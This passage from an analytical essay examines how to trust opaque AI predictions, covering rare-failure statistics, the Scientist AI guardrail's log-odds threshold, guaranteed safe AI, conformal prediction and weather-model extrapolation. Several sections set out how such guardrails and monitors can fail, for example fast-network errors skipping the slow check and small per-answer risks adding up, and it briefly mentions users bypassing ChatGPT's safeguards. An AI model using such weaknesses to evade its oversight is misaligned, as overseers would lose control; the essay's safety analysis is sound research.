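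A person has to read the theorem and its definitions to catch a wrong statement. These are usually far shorter than the proof, so it makes sense to require that they be legible. The proof can stay unreadable if the aim is only to know whether the theorem is true.

Outsiders also need access to what they are supposed to check. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. But it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. However well the proof is written, other mathematicians can't examine it until it is released.

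In the laboratory and the field, a test can share a flaw with the model. Grosso and colleagues warn that a network may learn quirks of a simulation instead of the physics. It will then do well on held-out simulated data, which has the same quirks, and fail on real collisions. Likewise, if a river gauge reads 20 centimetres too low, a network trained on its readings will learn to forecast levels that are 20 centimetres too low, and new readings from the same gauge will seem to confirm the forecasts. A second gauge would reveal the problem, so test data should come from a different source as well as a different date.

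### When the answer comes too late

Other checks are sound but too slow. Jakeman and colleagues mention forecasts of how much ice the Humboldt Glacier will have lost by 2100, but people deciding today how high to build a sea wall can't wait to see whether such forecasts are right. They can check how well the model predicted the past decade, but the next decades may be warmer than anything in its data. Drugs that cause damage only after many years of use raise a similar problem. A short trial may measure a usual early sign of the damage, such as a rise in a blood enzyme, but this helps only if the rise comes in time.

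In the cost model, a check that comes after the decision does not raise d. It can still improve the next decision if people could recover from the first mistake.

Rare harms are even harder to test for. Suppose that each time engineers rely on a network's forecast to open a dam's gates, the forecast leads to a disaster with probability p. The chance of no disasters in n independent openings is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So, to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, the engineers would need about 30,000 openings without a disaster, which would take 1,500 years at 20 openings a year.

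Even 3,000 openings over 150 years without a disaster would only rule out risks above about 1 in 1,000 per opening. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, the expected loss from each opening could be anything from almost nothing to $1 million. The engineers couldn't narrow that range using the network's record, and they would still have to decide whether to open the gates.

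## Safety-relevant claims

Most safety claims face the same difficulty as the dam engineers' forecasts, because serious failures are rare and even 3,000 trials without one are consistent with a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. This figure comes from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure, at 95% confidence.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about three per million miles.

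A clean record is also only weak evidence that a system is completely harmless. A harmless system is certain to pass 3,000 trials, but a system that fails once in 10,000 trials still has a 74% chance of passing them all. A clean record is therefore only 1.35 times as likely from a harmless system as from one with that failure rate.

A network can have high accuracy on test data and still miss dangerous cases. Suppose 10 of 10,000 test cases are dangerous. A network that labels every case safe is right 99.9% of the time but misses all ten. A better network might catch all ten, but ten cases are so few that it could still miss up to 26% of dangerous cases in general, at 95% confidence.

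All these figures are reliable only if the trials resemble later use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. People may also deliberately look for failures. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that tests of a neural network prove nothing beyond the cases tested. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even after it passes 120 tests, he says, we have no reason to trust the next answer. This is too strong, because if the tests were a random sample of the table, at most about 2.5% of its entries are likely to be wrong. But we still wouldn't know which entries those are, and the 2.5% figure doesn't limit the error rate for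 someone who always multiplies the same two numbers or is looking for a wrong entry, because they aren't choosing entries at random.

A theory can rule out many cases at once. Worden's example is the steam locomotive, which runs on rails and very rarely leaves them, so its safety case doesn't have to consider streets, fields or beaches.

### The guardrail's threshold

The 2026 Scientist AI design has to make a safety claim whenever it releases an answer. Its designers first specify a harmful event, H. The Predictor then estimates the probability of H if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* compares the two using log-odds:

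excess = logit Q(H | c, release) − logit Q(H | c, withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here c is the context, and a negative excess counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the answer if the excess reaches a threshold, α.

Suppose an official asks for a river forecast that will influence whether to open a dam's gates. Let H be the event that somebody downstream drowns. The Predictor estimates the probability of H to be 0.003 if the system releases the forecast and 0.001 if it does not.

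ln(0.003 / 0.997) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ −5.81 + 6.91 = 1.10

A threshold of 1.0, which lets an answer multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7, blocks the forecast. Raising the threshold to 1.4 allows the forecast and increases the maximum multiplier to about 4.1.

Because the rule compares odds, it can be strict about tiny risks and lenient about large ones, as these invented cases show.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Added chance (percentage points) | Excess log-odds | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 1.4 |
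|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 | 1.10 | Withhold | Release |
| 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.002 | 1.10 | Withhold | Release |
| 20% | 35% | 15 | 0.77 | Release | Release |

The answer in the last row adds by far the most danger, yet it passes both thresholds. In the 2025 design, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, the guardrail instead estimates the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and rejects the output if that probability is too high. This would reject the answer in the last row, but when the background risk is already 20%, it might also reject an answer that reduced the risk. A separate limit on the added probability would avoid both problems.

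Small errors can also change the decision. If the Predictor estimated 0.0027 instead of 0.003 in the flood example, the excess would fall to 0.995 and a threshold of 1.0 would no longer block the forecast. The team recommends setting α conservatively to allow for such errors, but they are slow to measure when the harm is rare. By the rule of three, checking an estimate of 1 in 1,000 against outcomes takes thousands of similar cases.

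Answers that each pass a safety check can together create an unacceptable risk. Suppose ten answers each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.9, and the increases add together. Each answer stays below a threshold of 1.0, but together they raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 89%. The 2026 paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole deployment. It suggests dividing that limit among the answers, although someone would first have to show how the individual increases combine. If a total limit of 2 were divided equally among 100 answers, each could add only 0.02, so the Predictor would have to distinguish a risk of 0.100% from one of 0.102%.

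The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option. That may be wrong at a dam in a record storm, because water could flow over the top while the engineers wait for a forecast. The paper says such cases need a separate analysis, and that a system controlling actions needs a safe default.

### Fast and slow estimates of harm

The guardrail rule allows the Predictor to calculate these probabilities either directly or, more slowly, with the Explainer's statements. The team describes the network's fast answers as brittle outside its training conditions, and expects the consistency checks on the Explainer's statements to make a false reassurance harder to sustain. Both are reasons to require the slower method for safety-relevant answers, whether or not anyone reads the explanation.

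The slow route could easily miss a rare harm if it relied only on random draws. Suppose somebody is likely to drown only if a campsite is occupied and its warning siren has failed, and the chance of both is 0.2%. There is an 82% chance that this combination never comes up in 100 rounds of draws. The system would need about 1,500 rounds to have a 95% chance of drawing it at least once.

It would be better if the Explainer listed the ways harm could happen and the Predictor estimated the probability of each one directly. Safety engineers already do something similar with fault trees, which break a failure into the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two backup components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² uses. An engineer who sees the siren in such an analysis can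 ask whether it shares a power supply with the campsite's telephone. If it does, their failures aren't independent, and the estimated probability of both failing is too low.

This kind of explanation takes time, and Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to filter every action an AI agent proposes. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, a fast check takes 0.05 seconds and a slow one takes 20 seconds. Checking the actions one after another would take about 8 minutes with the fast check and 56 hours with the slow one. More computers would shorten the total, but the agent would still wait 20 seconds before each action that depended on the last. Each check would take far longer if people also had to read the explanation.

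One compromise is to check every action with the fast network and send only the doubtful ones to the Explainer. If 2% of the actions were doubtful, the slow checks would take about 67 minutes a day. But the fast network's own estimates would then determine which actions get the slow check, so its most dangerous mistakes, confidently rating a harmful action as safe, would not reach the Explainer. Certain kinds of action, such as opening the dam's gates, should therefore always get the slow check, whatever the fast estimate.

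### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, want more than an estimate from a trained network. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. When a full proof isn't possible, they accept a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation, or a weaker guarantee that an estimate of that bound will approach the correct value with more computation.

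The AI itself can remain opaque. As with a theorem in Lean, people need to read the statement and its assumptions, but a computer can check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is near the bottom. Learned causal models that people test against known science rank higher, and causal models that domain experts have fully audited rank higher still. Bengio's approach would reach the lower of these two levels, or a higher one if its models passed further checks.

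A simple proof for the dam might start with three assumptions. For the next hour, no more than 500 cubic metres of water will enter the reservoir per second, the open gates will let out at least 400, and the reservoir has room for another 500,000 cubic metres. The water stored can then increase by at most:

(500 − 400) × 3,600 = 360,000 cubic metres

The water therefore cannot flow over the dam within the hour. This proof does not depend on which network recommended opening the gates, and a hydrologist can see which numbers to dispute. If inflow could reach 600 cubic metres per second, the stored water could increase by 720,000 cubic metres and the proof would fail.

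A proof is only as reliable as its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proven policy stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With hourly steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed chance of a safe year is only 42%. With an ε of 1 in a million, it is 99.1%, but establishing so small an error rate from an error-free record alone would take about 342 years. The engineers would need other evidence for their assumed limit on the inflow, such as the size of the valley and how much moisture the air above it can hold.

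### Can anyone model an open-ended world?

The main objection is that nobody has a good enough world model for the settings where a general AI would work. Andrew Dickson, whom *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes, argues that any guarantee would apply only to a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance mission to Mars, where engineers could guarantee that the lander's software matched its design, but not that the lander would reach the ground safely or that a transistor would not fail.

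The response is that a safety model can be imprecise as long as it is correct. It doesn't have to predict an exact temperature if it can correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Formal-methods researchers call this a sound overapproximation, meaning a model that includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not. The limit of 500 cubic metres per second is an example, if it is correct. Operators can also compare the model with incoming data and switch to a cautious backup when the two disagree. They can prove safety for one short period at a time, provided the backup can still regain control at the end of each period.

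This approach works for the reservoir but not for the people downstream. A model that allowed for everything people might do would have to allow for somebody standing in the riverbed whenever the gates opened, so the only provably safe policy would be to keep the gates shut. In comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader called the idea of useful sound approximations "risible", and another asked how anyone could produce one for human psychology. Worden also thinks a world model must cover people's social and mental lives, because an AI's actions can do unexpected harm there too.

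Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both readable and highly accurate. One of their replies is that an AI could carry out dangerous plans reliably only if accurate world models were possible, but such a model could be inside an opaque network, where nobody could audit it. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a reason to write the assumptions down even when nobody can prove anything from them.

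For now, the practical choice is to prove narrower claims. Engineers might prove that a river will stay below the level of a footpath, and use fences and sirens to keep people off the bank. Someone still has to judge whether that is enough to prevent drownings.

### How drug companies predict mutations

Chemical safety assessment already combines readable rules with statistical predictions. Structure-activity models predict a chemical's effects from its molecular structure. In 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for using these models in regulation. Under the first four, a model should have a defined outcome to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability and suitable measures of its fit and predictive power. Under the fifth, it should have "a mechanistic interpretation, if possible".

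A model with no known mechanism can therefore be acceptable, but every model must have a defined domain of applicability. This makes sense if regulators mostly need to know when to trust a prediction. A mechanism helps them judge whether a new chemical resembles the ones in the tests, but a good statistical model may be available years before anyone knows the mechanism.

The M7 guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for medicines, applies this approach to impurities that might damage DNA. Making a drug can leave traces of many other chemicals in it, and testing them all would be slow. Companies following M7 instead predict each one's result in the Ames test, which exposes bacteria to a chemical and counts mutations. They must use two methods, one that applies rules written by experts and one that finds statistical patterns in past results.

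An expert rule might flag an aromatic amine, a type of molecule that the body can convert into a form that attacks DNA. A toxicologist can then consider whether something next to the flagged part of the molecule would block that conversion. A statistical method may offer no comparable reason for its prediction, but it can pick up patterns that nobody has written a rule for.

If neither method finds a problem, M7 allows the company to treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without a laboratory test. If the methods give conflicting results, or one can't make a prediction, an expert can review the evidence and explain which result is more credible. For example, the expert may point out that the drug itself contains the same suspicious structure and has already passed the Ames test. The company can also run the Ames test on the impurity, and a negative result from a properly conducted test overrides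 the concern about its structure. Or it can keep the impurity below a strict limit, usually 1.5 micrograms a day for lifelong treatment.

In 2012, Krista Dobo and colleagues published a survey of how well drug companies' predictions had matched their Ames tests. When software alone cleared a chemical, it was right 94% of the time. With expert review, this rose to 99%. The improvement suggests that the experts caught some of the software's mistakes, whereas the people pricing apartments overlooked an obvious flaw. The experts had specialist knowledge, a specific question to answer, and results for similar chemicals to consult.

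But these percentages depend heavily on how many of the chemicals are mutagenic. Suppose a method misses 40% of mutagens and clears 90% of harmless chemicals. If 100 of 1,000 chemicals are mutagenic, it clears 810 harmless ones and 40 mutagens, so it is right about 95% of the chemicals it clears. If 500 are mutagenic, it clears 450 harmless ones and 200 mutagens, and is right about only 69%. The share of mutagens that a method catches is a better guide to its safety, and the results on that measure are far less reassuring than 94%. Masamitsu Honma and colleagues reported in 2019 that most of the 17 prediction tools they had tested on about 12,000 chemicals caught more than half of the mutagens.

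Using two methods helps most when they make different mistakes. If each misses 40% of mutagens independently, together they miss only 16%. If they miss exactly the same ones, the second method adds nothing. Rule-writers and statistical programs often use the same published Ames results, so the true figure is probably between 16% and 40%.

A Scientist AI could use the same procedure, with expert review whenever its fast and slow estimates disagree. However, both estimates would come from the same Predictor, so they would probably share more errors than M7's two methods do. A separate model, or rules written by engineers, would be a better check. M7 also has a cheap laboratory test to settle disagreements, but no equivalent test exists for deciding whether to open a dam's gates in a record storm.

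### Hazards missing from the list

The toxicologist checking an amine and the engineer checking a siren benefit from a theory of how a specific failure could happen. They can look for evidence of it, block it or monitor it. If they have only a probability of harm, they don't know what to look for. Dalrymple and colleagues credit better theory with much of the improvement in bridge safety. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with a later failure rate of less than 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections probably contributed too, but engineers could use them more effectively once they knew which parts carried the load.

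A theory cannot give the probability of a failure that nobody has thought of. In 2018, companies recalled batches of the blood-pressure drug valsartan because they contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. NDMA belongs to a group of chemicals that the M7 guideline already classed as unusually dangerous, and expert rules would have flagged it. But nobody had listed it as an impurity to assess, because they had not realised that a change in the manufacturing process years earlier could produce it. Chemists found it by analysing the drug. A dam similarly needs gauges and cameras downstream, even when there is a sound theory of how its gates could cause harm, because they can reveal a danger that the theory left out.

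## Extrapolations beyond the tested range

Dam engineers have to predict what a record storm will do to a river. That is an extrapolation, a prediction for conditions outside the range of the data used to build or test a model. Accuracy on held-out data is weak evidence of accuracy in such conditions, because they cover only the same range as the rest of the data. Two networks could predict the same floods for every storm of up to 50 millimetres and very different floods for a storm of 120 millimetres.

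### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction puts a range around a model's predictions and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. It needs only the model's past errors, so it works for opaque predictors. Suppose engineers have a trained network N and n further cases that were not in its training data. They calculate the error on each case, |y − N(x)|, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To cover the true value with probability 1 − α, they take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q. The range for a new case is N(x) ± q, and

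P(|y − N(x)| ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 storms and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 12 centimetres and the network predicts that the river will rise by 80 centimetres, the range is 68 to 92 centimetres.

This works because, if the new storm is no different in kind from the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that the 100 cases would be just as probable in any other order. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the range will then be wide.

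A record storm breaks the condition. Its rainfall is certain to be the highest of the 100, and if the network's errors grow with rainfall, the error for that storm will probably be the largest too. The network might predict a rise of 300 centimetres when the river rises by 380. The range of 288 to 312 would still be labelled 90%, but the ranges for storms of this size could miss the true rise every time.

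Even when conditions don't change, the guarantee holds only on average, so the range could miss every heavy storm if these made up 5% of cases. Statisticians can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new conditions. If none do, the corrected range becomes infinitely wide, so it always includes the true value but is useless as a prediction.

### A network that had not learned force

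Some extrapolations apply a model to a new kind of question rather than to more extreme conditions. Vafa and colleagues tested this with their orbit network, which had trained on 10 million simulated sequences and predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. They made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that determine where a planet goes next in Newtonian mechanics. They then trained the network a little further on each dataset and compared its answers for different orbits. It often gave similar answers for orbits where these quantities were very different, and different answers for orbits where they were nearly the same.

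They also trained it to predict force. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly, and on larger samples its predictions followed the five wrong laws described earlier. The formula search found Newton's law in every sample when applied to a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly, so neither the data nor the search caused the failure.

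Held-out orbits could not reveal this problem, because a network can predict them by continuing an ellipse. Liu and colleagues found signs that their repaired networks used either this method or a force calculation, depending on how many past positions they could use. With the last 100 positions, a linear fit to a network's internal states recovered the ellipse's dimensions with an R² of 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

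The networks that fitted ellipses predicted orbits better because they were less sensitive to noise, so someone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked a network that represented force less well. If a passing star then pulled a planet off course, the old ellipse would be wrong, while a calculation from forces would only need the star's pull as an extra term. Liu and colleagues expect representing force to give this kind of advantage in unfamiliar conditions, but they did not test for it.

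### Cyclones missing from the training data

Testing a network on more extreme conditions requires control over its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the FourCastNet weather network on different parts of the ERA5 record for 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. Another left out every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. A control version left out the same number of samples at random but kept the strong cyclones. Two more versions each left out strong cyclones from a single region, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. They trained each version five times and tested the resulting 25 networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

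All the versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, but they differed on the strongest storms. In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would first weaken and would stay at about Category 3 for the whole five days. These networks also predicted weakening when they started from cyclones stronger than any in their training data.

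Removing strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin harmed the forecasts much less. The resulting networks correctly predicted that every storm they were tested on in that basin would intensify, and in the Western Pacific they matched the full version on 3 of 13 storms. Strong cyclones in other basins helped the networks, but strong storms outside the tropics did not, even though their pressure falls just as low. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to the storms' energy sources, since tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour and storms at higher latitudes mainly from temperature contrasts.

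The researchers also checked the forecasts against an equation that strong cyclones approximately obey:

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is gravity, g, times the slope of a surface of equal pressure, whose height Z changes with distance r from the centre. V is the wind speed around the centre, and f depends on latitude and reflects the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, forecasts from both the full version and the version without strong cyclones did not satisfy the equation. Checking forecasts against it revealed a real fault, but the check would have flagged both good and bad forecasts of intensity.

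Sun and colleagues tested one network on one kind of weather. They expect similar results from other AI weather models because those models learn in much the same way, but checking this by training 25 versions of each would be expensive.

### Heat, cold and wind records

Record-breaking weather allows a larger test that needs no retraining. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They tested the models on 2020 values more extreme than any in the 1979–2017 data for the same place and calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave could supply many of the heat records.

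Two of the three AI models predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors than all three on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft ceiling.

However, measuring errors only where records occurred ignores false alarms, so it favours a model that predicts too many records. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include the earlier study's lead author, examined this problem in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* using forecasts for 2022. The table gives their results for heat records.

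| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that did not occur | Records predicted per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES misses the fewest heat records partly because it predicts about 50% more than occur. On a score that also counts false alarms, all three AI models beat it at longer lead times. But that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a similar miss, so it isn't neutral either. Biegert and colleagues conclude that the four models contain roughly the same information about extremes and differ mainly in how often they predict them. HRES also did better in the earlier study when the researchers selected cases where the forecast, instead of the observation, broke a record, which counts in that study's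 favour.

The trouble arises partly because each of these AI models gives a single forecast and is usually trained to keep the average error small. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 42 degrees and a 70% chance of 36. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 37.8 degrees. If the existing record is 40, that forecast gives no sign of the 30% chance that it will be broken.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by comparing ensembles, sets of forecasts that together give probabilities. It tested two AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI systems' squared error in the predicted probability of record heat was 24% and 21% lower than the physics-based ensemble's.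 Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction to the physics-based forecasts reduced that share to about WeatherNext 2's level, but lowered the squared error by only 14%.

These results depend on which dataset defines the records. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for the year and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the AI systems lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities of records at some times of day. When compared with observations from 5,778 weather stations, the AI systems again did better, by 7% to 19%. The study covers one variable in one year, and Wessel and colleagues say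 it doesn't rule out limits on extrapolation.

The evidence on cyclones is also mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational ones outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse than they did on rare sudden turns.

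The newer results are compatible with the failure that Sun and colleagues found. A temperature that would break the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a network may have trained on similar weather elsewhere. The networks that failed on Category 5 cyclones had not trained on strong tropical cyclones from any region. Forecasting a local record is therefore a weaker test of extrapolation than it seems.

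### Readable formulas also fail

A legible theory can extrapolate just as badly as an opaque model. Suppose y = x and y = sin x both fit measurements of y taken for x up to 0.3, with a typical error of 0.01. The two formulas differ by 0.0045 at x = 0.3, less than half the measurement error, but by 1.09 at x = 2. Conformal prediction with 90% coverage would put a range of about ±0.016 around either formula, so the two ranges would be far apart at x = 2.

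Reading the formulas shows where to measure, though it doesn't settle which is right. The difference between them is roughly x³/6, so doubling x makes it about eight times as large. At x = 0.3, it would take about 20 measurements for the difference to be twice the standard error of their average. At x = 0.6, the difference is 0.035, and one measurement would probably be enough.

Researchers could also look for where two opaque networks disagree most, but with a formula they can make a connection to a mechanism. If x is the angle of a pendulum in radians and y is the force pulling it back, as a fraction of its weight, then y = sin x follows from the direction of gravity. The rival formula implies a strong pull on a pendulum balanced straight up, where the true pull is zero.

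Even a well-supported theory can give poor forecasts. Physicists have tested the equations behind ECMWF's ensemble for much longer than anyone has tested an AI weather model, yet about two-fifths of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than all 50 of the ensemble's forecasts.

### Reporting more than one theory

Until somebody takes the extra measurement, a Scientist AI should report both formulas with their probabilities. Suppose the data favour neither formula, but sin x takes three more bits to write. Under the 2025 design's prior, y = x is then eight times as probable. The spread of the combined prediction includes both the measurement error and the disagreement between the formulas:

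spread² = 0.01² + (8/9) × (1/9) × (x − sin x)²

| x | Prediction of y = x | Prediction of y = sin x | Weighted average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.565 | 0.596 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.982 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 2.000 | 0.909 | 1.879 | 0.343 |

At x = 2 the average of 1.88 is misleading, because neither formula predicts a value near it. Reporting an 89% chance of about 2.00 and an 11% chance of about 0.91 is more useful. If values below 1 are dangerous, the reader needs to know there is an 11% chance of one.

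The formula y = x − x³/6 is almost identical to sin x at x = 0.3, but at x = 2 it predicts 0.67, while sin x is 0.91. Data from near x = 0.3 may not distinguish the two, so the system should reserve some probability for theories its search has missed.

It should also show where the odds come from. Here the data fit both formulas equally well, so the eight-to-one odds come entirely from the length of the formulas. For a pendulum, those odds favour the wrong formula. This problem is worst outside the range of the data, where the predictions of equally well-fitting theories can differ the most.

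### Sending a question to the right kind of model

A system has to recognise extrapolations before it can require a theory for them. Jakeman and colleagues recommend writing down the conditions in which people calibrated a model, those in which they validated it and those in which they intend to use it. Grosso and colleagues point out that nobody can feasibly prove that a large model will stay accurate under every relevant shift, so people have to test it after training to find its safe range. The scaffold around a Scientist AI could compare each new query with this written range.

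It could also measure how far the query is from the data. Checking one input at a time is not enough. Suppose rainfall and the river's level upstream usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. One day, rainfall is two standard deviations above average and the level is two below. Neither reading is very unusual, but the combination is. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

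d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here a and b are the two readings in standard deviations from their averages, and ρ is their correlation. The distance is 8.9 for this day, compared with 2.1 for a day when both readings are two standard deviations above average. A landslide may have blocked the valley upstream, and the network's training data may contain no such case.

Another check is to run several independently trained models and flag the query if they disagree, but the models can all be wrong in the same way. Sun and colleagues trained five networks without strong cyclones and ran each from 51 slightly different starting conditions. All five predicted that Hurricane Lee would stay much weaker than it became. Zhang and colleagues also found that different AI models tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they share training data. Agreement between models is therefore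 only weak evidence that a prediction is safe, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

Distance checks can also fail. A check on pressure alone would have passed the Category 5 cyclones, since the training data included equally low pressures outside the tropics. A check on location would have flagged storms that the networks could partly predict from training on storms in another ocean. More elaborate detectors can fail too. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that networks trained to estimate the probability of an image assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kinds of pictures in their training data.

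No detector is therefore reliable enough to decide alone, and a query should count as an extrapolation if any of the checks flags it. The system should then do one of the following:

- Supply a theory, with the reasons to expect its mechanism to keep working in the new conditions.
- Run a physical simulation, if people know the equations but cannot solve them by hand.
- Abstain, and name the measurement that would best separate the surviving theories.

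These checks can also be too cautious. Before the October 2026 results, it was reasonable to rely on the physics-based ensemble for record heat. Doing so automatically now would often make the probabilities worse. Record heat up to five days ahead is arguably within the tested range of WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, at least for records like those of 2022. The written range should therefore change as people test a model on new conditions, even if those conditions were rare or absent in its training data.

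### How weather services divide the work

Weather services already use both opaque and physics-based models. ECMWF has run an AI forecasting system alongside its physics-based one since February 2025 and added an AI ensemble that July. In December 2025, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced AI versions of its global forecasts and an ensemble that combines AI and physics-based forecasts. NOAA said its first AI model improved forecasts of tropical cyclones' tracks but worsened forecasts of their intensity.

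The services use both kinds of model to forecast the same weather, and forecasters can compare or combine the results. This is not quite selective legibility, which would mean using one model for routine days and the other for extremes. Adding an AI model takes little extra computing, since it can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based one. But most AI models still need a physics-based system to turn observations into a complete picture of the current weather before they can start.

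The physics-based models are also only partly legible. A meteorologist can read the equations and question how a model represents clouds, but nobody can follow every calculation behind tomorrow's forecast.

Sebastian Engelke and Erich Fischer, who worked on the first study of records, want to keep physics-based models. In a statement from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Engelke called them "indispensable" for the most extreme events. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer called the findings a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly. The newer results weaken Engelke's claim for heat a few days ahead, but not the case for running both kinds of model, because researchers have not tested the AI systems on heat far beyond the records of 2022.

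Hybrid models combine both kinds of calculation. NeuralGCM calculates large-scale air movement from physical equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes, such as cloud formation. Wessel and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it does not forecast temperature near the ground. When Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues introduced NeuralGCM in 2024, they reported that it could track the climate over several decades but did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The equations for air movement would still hold in a much warmer world, but the network learned from the climate of recent decades.

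## Findings that guide public policy

If a council relies on a neural network's flood predictions to forbid building on somebody's land, the network's good record may not satisfy the owner. Even if the network is right about 95% of plots, she may believe hers is among the other 5%.

If a council's flood map comes from a theory, a landowner can argue that the theory ignores a new embankment or overstates how fast water runs off a nearby hill. If the map comes from an opaque network, she can correct a wrong input, such as the height of her land, and ask the council to run the network again. But she can't argue that the network gives height too little weight, because nobody knows how it uses height.

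People can sometimes contest a decision using the data and code behind it, without a readable theory. Houston's school district used scores from a private company's program to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The company kept the program secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. In 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers to go to trial on their claim that this secrecy denied them due process, and the district settled. With the data and code, the teachers could have looked for mistakes in their own scores. They would have needed a readable theory only to dispute how the program weighed their pupils' test results.

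### Value judgements inside a model

People may also want to dispute a value judgement that a model contains. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, discusses a study of racial bias in US police stops. The study's records listed each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers suggested that drivers could report their own race, or that someone else could judge it from the driving licence photograph. One method might reveal bias where another does not, and choosing among them involves a view about what race is.

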